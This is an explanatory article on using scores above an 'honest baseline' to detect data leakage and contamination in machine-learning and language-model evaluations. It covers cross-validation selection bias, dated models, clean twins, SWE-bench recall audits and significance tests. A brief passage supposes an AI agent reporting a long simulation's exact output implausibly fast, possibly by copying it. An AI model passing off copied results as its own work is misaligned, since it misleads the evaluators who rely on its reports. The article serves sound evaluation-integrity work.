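# Scores Above the Honest Baseline as a Sign of Leakage in AI Evaluations

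## Why a score can be too good

Developers fit a machine-learning model to one set of examples, the training data, and then measure it on a different set, the test data. They keep the two apart because a model can do well on examples it was trained on simply by memorizing them. Evaluators usually want to know how the model will do on new cases, such as next year's patients or events that have yet to happen. They therefore keep some material out of training, called held-out material, and use the model's score on it to estimate performance on new cases.

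The estimate goes wrong when there is leakage, meaning any route by which information about the held-out material reaches the system under test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it statistically as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, which arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. That relationship is absent from the population the researchers want to make claims about, so the test score is usually too high. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, from their newsletter AI Snake Oil, compares leakage to giving away the answers before an exam.

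Contamination is leakage through training data. A language model trained on a large scrape of the web may have already seen the test questions and their answers. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count something as contamination only if it gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test example. They exclude general fluency in the language and practice on similar tasks. They also generally exclude exposure to the test questions without the answers, although they expect it to raise scores too.

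### The principle and its premises

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model would forecast the events of some past year if it had no record of that year. The trustworthy way to find out is to train a new model only on data from before that year. The honest baseline is the score of a reference that had no access to the held-out material. A model trained from scratch is the ideal reference, though cheaper ones exist.

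Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so evaluators use cheaper methods meant to approximate the honest baseline. They may instruct an existing model to ignore what it learned about the year. They may run an unlearning procedure, which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular data. Or they may trust that a filter kept the material out of the training data.

Now suppose the stand-in forecasts the year better than the fresh model does. The amount by which it does better is the excess, and it is odd, because a model that truly lacked the information should have no advantage. Three premises lie behind that expectation:

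1. The stand-in has no information about the held-out material that the reference lacks.
2. The stand-in has no more of anything else that helps, such as compute, other training data or tuning.
3. Both face the same task and the same test items, and the evaluator scores them with the same metric.

If all three premises hold, the stand-in should on average score no higher than the reference. If it scores higher by more than chance can explain, at least one premise is false. Leakage would make premise 1 false, but a stand-in with a larger training budget could also score higher without any leakage. The evidence for leakage is stronger when the evaluator designs the comparison so that the other two premises hold, for instance by giving both systems the same training budget and test items.

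A score at or below the honest baseline does not rule out leakage. A stand-in might lose ten points because the instruction to ignore its knowledge confuses it, and gain eight from leaked answers. It would then score two points below the baseline despite the leak.

"Better" depends on the metric. For accuracy, the share of correct answers, higher is better, and the excess is the stand-in's score minus the reference's. For loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what actually came next in a text, lower is better and the subtraction turns round. Forecasting studies often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

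$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that happens scores 0.01, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so a suspiciously good forecaster is one whose score is too low. Unlearning researchers also use relearning, in which they briefly train a model further on the removed material and count the steps it needs to recover that material. Fewer steps is the better result, and a model that needs fewer than one that never saw the material probably still holds some of it.

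### Finding a signal in pure noise

The clearest example of the principle comes from cross-validation, and statisticians worked it out well before large language models existed. Cross-validation is a way of testing a model when data are scarce. The analyst splits the data into, say, ten "folds", fits the model on nine, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has served once as the test. The average of the ten errors estimates the error on new cases.

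Section 7.10.2 of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, covers the mistake. *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of Stanford University lecture notes that assigns that section, works through a version with simulated data for 200 people. Each person has 1,000 gene measurements, all random noise, and a coin flip decides whether the person "has cancer". No rule can therefore be expected to have less than 50% error on new people.

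The analyst in the example first uses data from all 200 people to pick the 20 genes that differ most between the cancer group and the rest. The analyst then cross-validates a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on those 20 genes. The error is 3%, according to the notes.

Some of the 1,000 columns of noise will correlate with the coin flips by chance. Because the analyst chose genes using everyone's labels, the chosen genes correlate with the labels in every fold, including whichever one is the test fold. The regression never trains on the test fold, but the choice of genes still gives it information about that fold's labels. When the analyst repeats the selection in each round, using only the nine training folds, the estimate returns to nearly 50%.

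The 3% error looks too low for this design. Genes that pass the selection each differ between the groups by roughly 0.38 standard deviations. Twenty such genes together separate the groups by about 1.7 standard deviations, so a linear rule still misclassifies about one person in five. A 20% error on data with no signal would illustrate the point just as well, and a published simulation illustrates it more strongly.

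*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation with no real classes to find. The experimenters generated 20 profiles of 6,000 genes from a single distribution and arbitrarily labelled ten "Class 1" and ten "Class 2". When they chose the genes using all 20 profiles and then cross-validated, 90.2% of the simulated data sets gave zero errors. This was barely better than using no cross-validation, which gave zero errors in 98.2% of the data sets. When they chose the genes within the cross-validation, the median was 11 errors out of 20, about what guessing produces.

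However, the honest procedure's results ranged from 0 to 20 errors. With so few cases, a perfect score on pure noise can occur without a leak, which is why the principle applies only to scores that exceed the honest baseline by more than chance would explain.

With real data nobody knows the true error in advance, so there has to be a reference to compare against. McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, used 78 breast-cancer patients from an earlier study by van 't Veer and colleagues. The task was to predict from 5,422 genes which patients would develop distant metastases within five years. Write $t$ for the full data, $t_{(j)}$ for the data without patient $j$, and $s(\cdot)$ for the set of genes that the selection procedure picks from whatever data it receives. In the simplest form of cross-validation,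 which leaves out one patient at a time, the flawed and the sound error rates are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} Q\big[c_j,\; r(y_j;\, t_{(j)},\, s(t))\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} Q\big[c_j,\; r(y_j;\, t_{(j)},\, s(t_{(j)}))\big]$$

where $r$ is the prediction for a patient with gene profile $y_j$, $c_j$ is the patient's true class, and $Q$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The formulas differ in one place. In the flawed version the selection runs on $t$, which includes the patient under test; in the sound version it runs on $t_{(j)}$, which does not. McLachlan and his co-authors computed the ten-fold equivalents at every stage as they cut down the number of genes. Four of the stages:

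| Genes kept | Error, genes chosen on all patients | Error, genes chosen inside each fold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 5,422 (no selection) | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Here the sound procedure serves as the honest baseline and the flawed procedure as the stand-in. With 64 genes the excess is 0.23, enough to make a mediocre predictor look like a useful clinical test. In the last row, where there is no selection and so no way for the labels to leak, the excess is zero. That row is the best evidence that selection caused the excess, because the patients and the type of model are the same in every row.

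The reference can itself leak if an analyst uses it to choose the number of genes. The lowest figure in the right-hand column is 0.29, for both eight and 256 genes. It is the best of fourteen estimates on the same patients, so choosing eight genes because of it is another selection made using the test labels. McLachlan and colleagues correct for this with a second layer of cross-validation, which also repeats the choice of gene count inside each fold.

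The error affected the original breast-cancer research. According to Simon, the investigators made two estimates of how often their predictor misjudged patients who had stayed free of disease. The improper estimate was 12 of 44 (27%), and the proper one was 18 of 44 (41%). The proper estimate appeared only in supplementary results on a website, and the improper one got more attention.

### Leakage in published science

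Twenty years after Simon's warning, Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, surveyed fields that had taken up machine learning and found leakage in most of those that anyone had checked. They sort leakage into eight types. Four come from failing to separate training and test data properly: having no test set, preprocessing the two sets together, selecting features using both, and leaving duplicates across the split. The fifth is giving the model inputs it could not legitimately have. One study, for example, predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. The remaining three arise when the test set does not match the population of interest, because it predates the training data, is not independent of it (as when both sets contain scans of the same patient), or comes from a biased sample.

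Kapoor and Narayanan looked most closely at research on predicting civil war. Political scientists had long used logistic regression for this, with inputs such as national income and type of government. Several papers then reported far better results, in some cases almost perfect ones, from more complex methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a literature search and narrowed them to the 12 that predicted civil war on a separate test set and had released complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors. These four were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, and all had appeared in top-ten journals in their fields.

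In one of the four papers, the researchers filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so the test cases influenced the training set. Two others wrongly reused a data set with values already filled in. The fourth used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected each error and reran the analysis. In three cases, the complex models then did no better than logistic regression. In the remaining one, by Wang, the advantage in area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

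Logistic regression is a weaker reference than a model trained from scratch without the held-out material. A random forest may beat it fairly by picking up patterns that a simpler model cannot express, and the leaks affected both kinds of model, though they raised the scores of the complex ones more. The reported advantage was therefore a reason to check the code, since none of the errors was visible in the text of the papers, and the corrected reruns proved that leakage had inflated it. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend being more suspicious of a result that beats the known limit when researchers know roughly how predictable something is, which takes less work than checking code. The coin-flip example is the extreme case, because the limit is exactly 50%.

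Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of those, out of the 171 papers it examined. The total can't be used to estimate how common leakage is across science, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected the reviews they could find rather than a systematic sample. They describe their survey as a lower bound. Not every paper on the list reached a wrong conclusion, but in each case the evidence is weaker than the paper claimed.

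### Excess, cause and amount

When a score looks suspicious, evaluators need to establish separately whether it exceeds the honest baseline, whether leakage is the cause, and how much of the score the leakage accounts for.

If chance could produce the gap between a score and the baseline, the gap doesn't yet need leakage to explain it. Many studies never rule out chance. Nine of the 12 civil-war papers compared models without a significance test or any measure of uncertainty. In one of these, Blair and Sambanis reported that their model beat several alternatives with an AUC of 0.85. The test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and when Kapoor and Narayanan calculated the uncertainty, the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95 and the advantage over the alternatives was not statistically significant.

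Showing that leakage caused a high score requires a different kind of evidence, preferably from closing the suspected route, changing nothing else, and scoring again. The civil-war reruns did this and also measured the size of the effect. Leakage accounted for 0.13 of the 0.14 advantage in Wang's paper.

Even when a model is contaminated, the contamination may account for only a small part of its excess score. Palavalli and colleagues deliberately contaminated GPT-2 Large, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by training it further on the test examples of several summarisation data sets. They then fine-tuned it on the ordinary training examples. Most of the contaminated versions beat a model that had received only the fine-tuning, often by a wide margin. But models given the same extra training on an equal number of similar examples from outside the test set mostly did about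 as well as the contaminated ones. Much of the gain seems to have come from extra training on the same kind of text, and only a little from exposure to the answers.

The contaminated scores therefore look inflated compared with the fine-tuned model's, but mostly not compared with those of the models that had equal practice. The measured effect may be too small, because GPT-2's original training data are not public and may already have included some of the test examples. The paper therefore treats its figures as a lower bound. When contamination came at a later stage, through fine-tuning directly on the test examples, the resulting model outscored all the others.

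## Choosing and building the honest baseline

How well the three premises hold (no hidden information, no other advantage, the same test) depends largely on the reference. References that take fewer resources than full retraining fail to secure at least one of these premises, so evaluators have to decide which innocent explanation for a high score they can accept leaving open.

### Full retraining and the clean twin

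In a full retraining, the developer repeats the suspect model's entire training without the held-out material. This produces a clean twin, a model trained the same way in every other respect. It is the only reference that can satisfy all three premises for the suspect model itself.

Building this baseline requires a second training run. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that the model reads. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens therefore needs about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Each model of that size in *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) took about 2,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. A model with ten times the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens would take 26 times as many chip-hours, or about 52,000. The largest commercial models need far more, and outsiders rarely have the data or code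 to repeat the training, even if they could afford it.

Retraining fails as a reference if copies or paraphrases of the material survive the removal, or if the twin differs from the suspect in some further way. Seven things need to match:

| Condition | What the two models should share |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The same design and number of parameters |
| Token count | The same amount of text read in training, counting repeats |
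| Compute | The same number of training operations, on the same schedule |
| Post-training | The same later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, also without the held-out material |
| Prompts | The same instructions, worked examples, answer format and number of attempts |
| Seeds | Several runs of each model, because random starting weights and data order change the score |
| Replacement text | Text of the same kind and quality in place of the held-out material |

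The replacement text is easy to get wrong. If the developer deletes the material without replacing it, the twin trains on less text, and if the remaining text is repeated to make up the difference, the twin trains on that text more often. Ordinary web text may not be a fair substitute when the held-out material was useful practice for the test. In the GPT-2 contamination experiment, models trained on similar examples from outside the test set showed most of the same gain.

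In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained small models of Classical Chinese on collections with different end dates, using the same architecture and number of training steps. The collection ending in 1644 held 773 million tokens and the one ending in 1840 held 1.24 billion. Each model was trained on 2.36 billion tokens in total, which meant about three passes through the first collection and two through the second. The earlier cutoff also removed too much, because Liu applied it by dropping every book labelled as Qing dynasty (1644–1911), including Qing compilations of much older writing.

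### Matched pairs of small models

Evaluators who can't retrain the suspect model can train two small models, one with the suspected leaked material and one without. Liu's models have 294 million parameters and took about four hours each to train on a single H100 chip. One comparison tested how much court records written after the intended cutoff help a model. Liu measured how much harder accounts of events after 1840 were for each model than accounts of events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. The ratio was 1.33 without the later records and 1.16 with them, where 1 means no extra difficulty.

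Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set of pairs in *Hubble*. The "standard" models train on English web text. The "perturbed" models train in the same way on almost the same text, with added passages that include book extracts, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions. The eight core models cover every combination of standard or perturbed, 1 or 8 billion parameters, and 100 or 500 billion training tokens.

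The team first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched passages they meant to insert, because the standard models might otherwise have trained on those passages. They then randomly assigned each passage a number of copies, from zero to 256. To insert a copy, they picked a training sequence, spliced the passage into a gap between two documents, and cut the sequence back to its original length. The perturbed model therefore trains on the same number of tokens as the standard one, in nearly the same order. The copies make up 0.08% of the smaller training set, and the perturbed models did no worse on general benchmarks.

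Because passages are assigned at random, those with zero copies are of the same kind as the inserted ones, so researchers can also use the perturbed model's scores on them as a baseline. They can then score both groups with the standard model to check that the inserted passages weren't easier to begin with.

To save on training runs, Wei and colleagues put every kind of passage into the same perturbed models. To check whether one kind affected how well the models memorized another, they trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with passages from only one area: copyright, privacy or benchmark questions. Each behaved like the combined model when tested on its own area. But the core design has only one model for each combination, so it can't show how much a score would vary if the training were repeated with another seed.

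In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a set of sentence puzzles, models did worse on questions they had seen in another prompt format than on questions they had never seen. An evaluator who changes the format between training and testing could therefore miss a leak.

A pair of small models can satisfy all three premises, but only for those models, and the size of the effect may not carry over to a larger one. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized passages from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models did, and the same number of copies had less effect in a larger training set. The finished model had not memorized passages inserted only in the first quarter of training, but inserting them in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout. A frontier model may differ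 from the small pair in its size, the size of its training set, and when it saw the passages, so finding no excess in the small pair is weak evidence that the large model is clean.

### Models that stop at a date

If someone else has already released a model trained only on text from before a certain date, an evaluator may only need to test it. The same model can serve as a baseline for every event after its knowledge cutoff. The usual problem is that it is weaker than the system under test.

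In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Varnum and colleagues (2026) still counted it among the largest models of this kind in September. Talkie's makers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and training compute on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text.

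On average, talkie scored lower than its twin on standard language-model tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that differences in subject matter and text quality explain the rest. Talkie's training text was all transcribed from paper, often badly. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

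The modern twin is therefore not strictly a clean twin. The two models match in architecture and compute, but their training texts differ in almost every way, not only in whether they postdate 1930. If the modern model does better on a test, the cause could be leaked answers, cleaner text or a better grounding in the subject.

Talkie is more useful when it succeeds. Given examples of Python programs in the prompt, it wrote a few correct new ones, although its training data ends decades before Python existed. The successes were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. A model can do this much without having memorized any Python, so a similar result from a modern model can be explained without a leak.

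### Yearly models for finance

Economists use dated models to avoid lookahead bias when they test trading strategies on past news. A language model trained on text about what happened next can make a strategy look better than it would have been. Several groups have trained a separate model for each year, so that the model used on news from 2015, for example, was trained on nothing later than 2014.

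In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series of language models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They built it by continuing to train a 1999 model on later text, which takes less compute than training a new model from scratch for each year. But the later models have had more training as well as newer information, so models from different years are not perfectly matched.

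The same team's follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), used a chat version of ChronoGPT to classify news headlines as favourable or unfavourable for a company's stock. The test strategy bought stocks with favourable news and bet against those with unfavourable news. Its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the return fluctuates, was 0.95. The same strategy reached 1.53 with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat and 1.76 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which have no such restriction on their training data.

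The excess is large, but Qwen was trained on about 31 times as many tokens as ChronoGPT, and Llama has twice as many parameters. He and colleagues therefore treat ChronoGPT's score as a lower bound on what the other two models could predict without leakage. By that measure, at least 54% of Llama's apparent predictive power and 62% of Qwen's would remain without leakage. The rest reflects both leakage and ordinary differences in ability.

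DatedGPT comes closer to a matched comparison. Yan and colleagues trained twelve models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens each, using the same architecture but different cutoffs, from 2013 to 2024. They then ran a similar headline strategy. In the honest version, the model with the previous year's cutoff judged each year's headlines, and the Sharpe ratio was 3.20. When the 2024 model judged every year's headlines, the ratio rose to 3.65. The excess of 0.45 is about an eighth of the leaky ratio.

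Some of it could still come from better training data. The average score on general benchmarks rose from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 one. Yan and colleagues think data quality is an unlikely explanation, partly because every model had the same training budget. The series also shows why the honest and leaky models need the same post-training. Without it, the honest strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.78. Comparing an untuned honest model with a tuned leaky one would have produced an excess of 2.87, nearly all of it unrelated to the leak.

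Yan and colleagues also ran the test on ChronoGPT and found no significant benefit from information about later events, which they attributed to the model's weak performance on the task. If a model can barely use the information in a headline, information about what happened afterward can't help it much.

Larger dated models are reducing the handicap. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained dated models with up to 4 billion parameters on as much as a trillion tokens. These models' common-sense reasoning and language comprehension approach those of Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, which trained on text without a date limit.

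### When the reference leaks

A leak in the reference raises the honest baseline. The excess shrinks, and a leaking stand-in can pass as clean.

Levine and colleagues describe models like talkie as "contamination-free by construction", but some modern text leaked into talkie's training data. Some modern documents have the wrong date in library records, and old books may contain introductions or footnotes that an editor added much later. The team's classifier for anachronistic phrases missed some of this text. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Talkie is therefore a doubtful reference for questions about the 1930s and 1940s. The leaks matter less for the Python test, since footnotes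 in old books are unlikely to contain Python.

Scanned books contain other modern traces. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from the texts for their own model, TypewriterLM. They note that an earlier model trained on nineteenth-century London texts still produced the words "Digitized by Google". More accurate transcription software doesn't necessarily help, because systems based on modern AI models sometimes insert modern facts into the text, according to Levine and colleagues.

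Liu's first attempt at a pre-1840 Chinese collection went wrong because the books had no publication dates. A program assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The collection had very little text from after 1644, yet it contained twentieth-century works.

Liu rebuilt the collection and searched it for late names and phrases. The names that the cleaning program had used as filters were gone, which showed only that the program had run. Liu then searched for markers that the program had not used, and found at least four books apparently written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor working in 1924. None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this contamination. Asking a dated model about later events is therefore not enough to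 show that its training text is free of later material. Someone has to audit the text itself, with markers that the filter didn't use.

Post-training can add modern information even to a clean model. Levine and colleagues took talkie's first question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during further training, and finished by training it on synthetic conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version of talkie spoke in listicles after this process. When knowledge of later events matters, talkie before post-training is the safer reference, though it is harder to prompt.

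Other groups restrict the vocabulary. Luo and colleagues accept an answer for post-training only if its words come from the historical source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". Yan and colleagues apply a similar rule to both questions and answers, and a program rejects any pair that breaks it. A modern model still writes the pairs, so its choice of questions could reflect some hindsight about which facts turned out to matter.

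For pretraining, Yan and colleagues filter web pages by when a crawler collected them, not when someone wrote them. This errs on the safe side, because a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s but can't contain news from 2016.

He and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to screen existing conversations and kept only those it rated, with the highest confidence, as needing no knowledge from after 1999. They acknowledge that GPT-4.1 can make mistakes. As a check, they asked each ChronoGPT model to complete sentences about six US presidential elections and six major events. No model gave a correct answer for anything after its cutoff. Such a small test would detect heavily repeated facts, but it could easily miss a stray document about a particular company.

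### References that need no new model

An evaluator can also give the same model questions whose answers did not exist when its training data ended, instead of finding another model. This requires little beyond waiting for events to happen, and it keeps the model's size and training the same. However, the comparison assumes that the old and new questions are equally hard, and they may not be. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. Luo and colleagues point out that reported and effective cutoff dates differ even for modern models.

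Writing a new test of equal difficulty avoids the wait, but it requires expert writers and a trial to show that the difficulty is equal. The new test can guarantee that the model has no hidden information only while the questions stay private.

A blind baseline is a predictor denied the information that the task is supposed to require, such as a program that sees the answer options but not the question. It takes almost no effort to build. If it does better than chance, the options themselves reveal something about the answer. An honest model that reads the question should beat it, so a score above a blind baseline is not by itself a sign of leakage. Blind baselines are mainly useful for checking the test, including tests of membership inference.

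### Ceilings and wrong answer keys

The easiest reference to set up is a limit that no honest system can pass. It requires no model, so the evaluator doesn't have to match size or training, but the evaluator must be right about the limit.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the official answer to five of them is wrong. A perfect solver gives the true answer every time, matches 95 of the official answers and scores 95. More generally, if $N$ is the number of questions and $w$ the number with wrong keys, the expected score is

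$$(N-w)\,a + w\,q$$

where $a$ is the solver's chance of answering a soundly keyed question correctly, and $q$ is its chance of giving the official wrong answer on the others. For the perfect solver, $a$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.

Now suppose a model scores 99. At most 95 of those points can come from sound questions, so the model must have reproduced at least four of the five wrong answers. Even blind guessing among four options on those five questions would have only a 1 in 64 chance of matching four or more. The model more likely learned the answer key.

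However, a model might give the same wrong answer as the key without having seen the test if that answer is a common misconception. Evaluators can check this by giving the five wrongly keyed questions to people who haven't seen the key. They should also look at those five questions separately, whatever the total score. A model that gets 89 sound questions right and reproduces four wrong keys scores 93, which is below the ceiling but just as suspicious as a score above it.

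Physical limits can also serve as baselines. If a simulation takes ten hours on the computer provided and an AI agent reports the exact output after two minutes, the agent may have copied the output from somewhere. It may instead have found a faster method, in which case the evaluator was wrong about the limit.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, turned out to have many flawed answer checks. OpenAI released it in 2024 with 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see.

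OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. Others checked for features that the description didn't include. The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, not to the whole benchmark.

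If all 82 tasks were impossible to pass honestly and the other 418 were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score OpenAI cited at the time was 80.9%, so the total alone would not have suggested leakage. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 individual tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and placed its introduction around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the software being fixed. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but it was still leakage because the task gave the model code from before the change.

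To look for more direct evidence of recall, OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix, so a separate model checked whether it had revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a fix when given only the task's identification number.

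The audit showed that the models had seen some of the material. It did not measure how many points this added to their scores, which would require a clean twin of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning method found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

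## Comparing the scores and ruling out innocent causes

Suppose a developer trains five models from scratch without the held-out material, changing only the random seed, and tests them on 1,000 questions. They score 60.5, 61.8, 59.9, 62.4 and 60.4. The mean is 61.0, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean, is 1.05. The stand-in scores 66, which is 5 points above the mean.

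To find out whether chance could explain the excess, the evaluator works out how high a sixth honest run might score:

$$t = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}} = \frac{66-61.0}{1.05\times\sqrt{1.2}} \approx 4.3$$

Here $x$ is the stand-in's score, and $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ reference runs. The 1 under the root allows for random variation in the new score, and the $1/n$ for uncertainty about the mean. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the evaluator compares the result with a t-distribution on $n-1=4$ degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than the normal curve. A sixth honest run would score this high about 6 times in 1,000. An evaluator who treated the 1.05 as exact and used the normal curve would instead get a probability of about one in a million.

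The test comes from neuropsychology, where researchers often compare one patient with a few healthy people. Crawford and Garthwaite examined five t-tests for this purpose in *Single case research in neuropsychology* and found that three were equivalent and gave far too many false positives. The familiar one-sample t-test has this fault because it divides by $s/\sqrt{n}$, as if the single score were an exact average. In the example, it would give 10.6 instead of 4.3.

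The number of reference runs matters a great deal when it is very small. If the standard deviation stayed at 1.05, these would be the smallest excesses to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level:

| Reference runs | Smallest significant excess (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.9 |

Rezwan, Docherty and colleagues (2015), in *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data*, saw a similar pattern when they used the test to look for abnormal DNA methylation in individual patients. With five controls, the test missed the main disease site in one group of patients. With 20, it found every known abnormal region, and adding more controls helped little.

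The test also assumes that honest scores roughly follow a normal curve. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* warns that false positives become more common when a small control group scores close to the maximum. A benchmark on which honest models score 98% would have the same problem.

### Pairing by item

All five seeds answered the same 1,000 questions, so the spread of their scores doesn't reflect the luck of which questions are on the test. An honest stand-in may happen to suit these questions better than the reference does. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of noise:

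$$\operatorname{Var}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

$A$ is a model's score on question $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in its answer. The first term on the right is variation between questions, and the second is variation between answers to the same question. Averaging over repeated runs of the test reduces only the second.

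Pairing by item reduces the noise from the choice of questions. The evaluator subtracts the baseline's score from the stand-in's on each question, then averages the differences. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing would cut the standard error of a comparison between two models in the invented example from about 2.2 points to 1.5. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

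A model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, so 100 questions on ten passages provide less evidence than 100 unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons when questions are clustered this way. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 paper by Messing found that typical evaluation procedures report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, an excess that seems to be three standard errors is only one and a half.

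An evaluator can test the procedure by running it on cases where the answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. For leakage, an evaluator could treat one of the clean seeds as the stand-in and check that no excess appears, then repeat the procedure with a model deliberately given some of the answers, where an excess should appear.

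### From excess to leakage

The t-test deals only with chance. To estimate how likely leakage is, the evaluator also needs to know how often leakage and innocent causes each produce a significant excess.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of stand-ins of this kind leak, and that a leaking one shows a significant excess 60% of the time. If innocent causes produce an excess in 5% of clean stand-ins, Bayes' rule gives

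$$P(\text{leak}\mid\text{excess}) = \frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.05} = 75\%$$

A 5% significance threshold keeps the false positive rate at 5% only if chance is the only innocent cause. If the stand-in might also have a better starting model or an easier test, that rate could be 20%, and the probability of leakage falls to 43% even though the excess is the same size. Ruling out these other causes strengthens the evidence for leakage because it lowers the false positive rate.

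### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a team tries 20 stand-in schemes, all equally good and none leaking, and reports the best. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the best scheme would score about 63 in the example. If the 66 was the best of 20, the evaluator should multiply its 0.006 probability by 20, which gives 0.12 and is no longer significant.

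Rerunning the winning scheme with new seeds on the same questions can show whether its high score came from luck or a leak. The score will fall back towards 61 if the first run was lucky, but will stay high if answers leaked. Testing on new questions would not distinguish the two, because the advantage from leaked answers would disappear there too.

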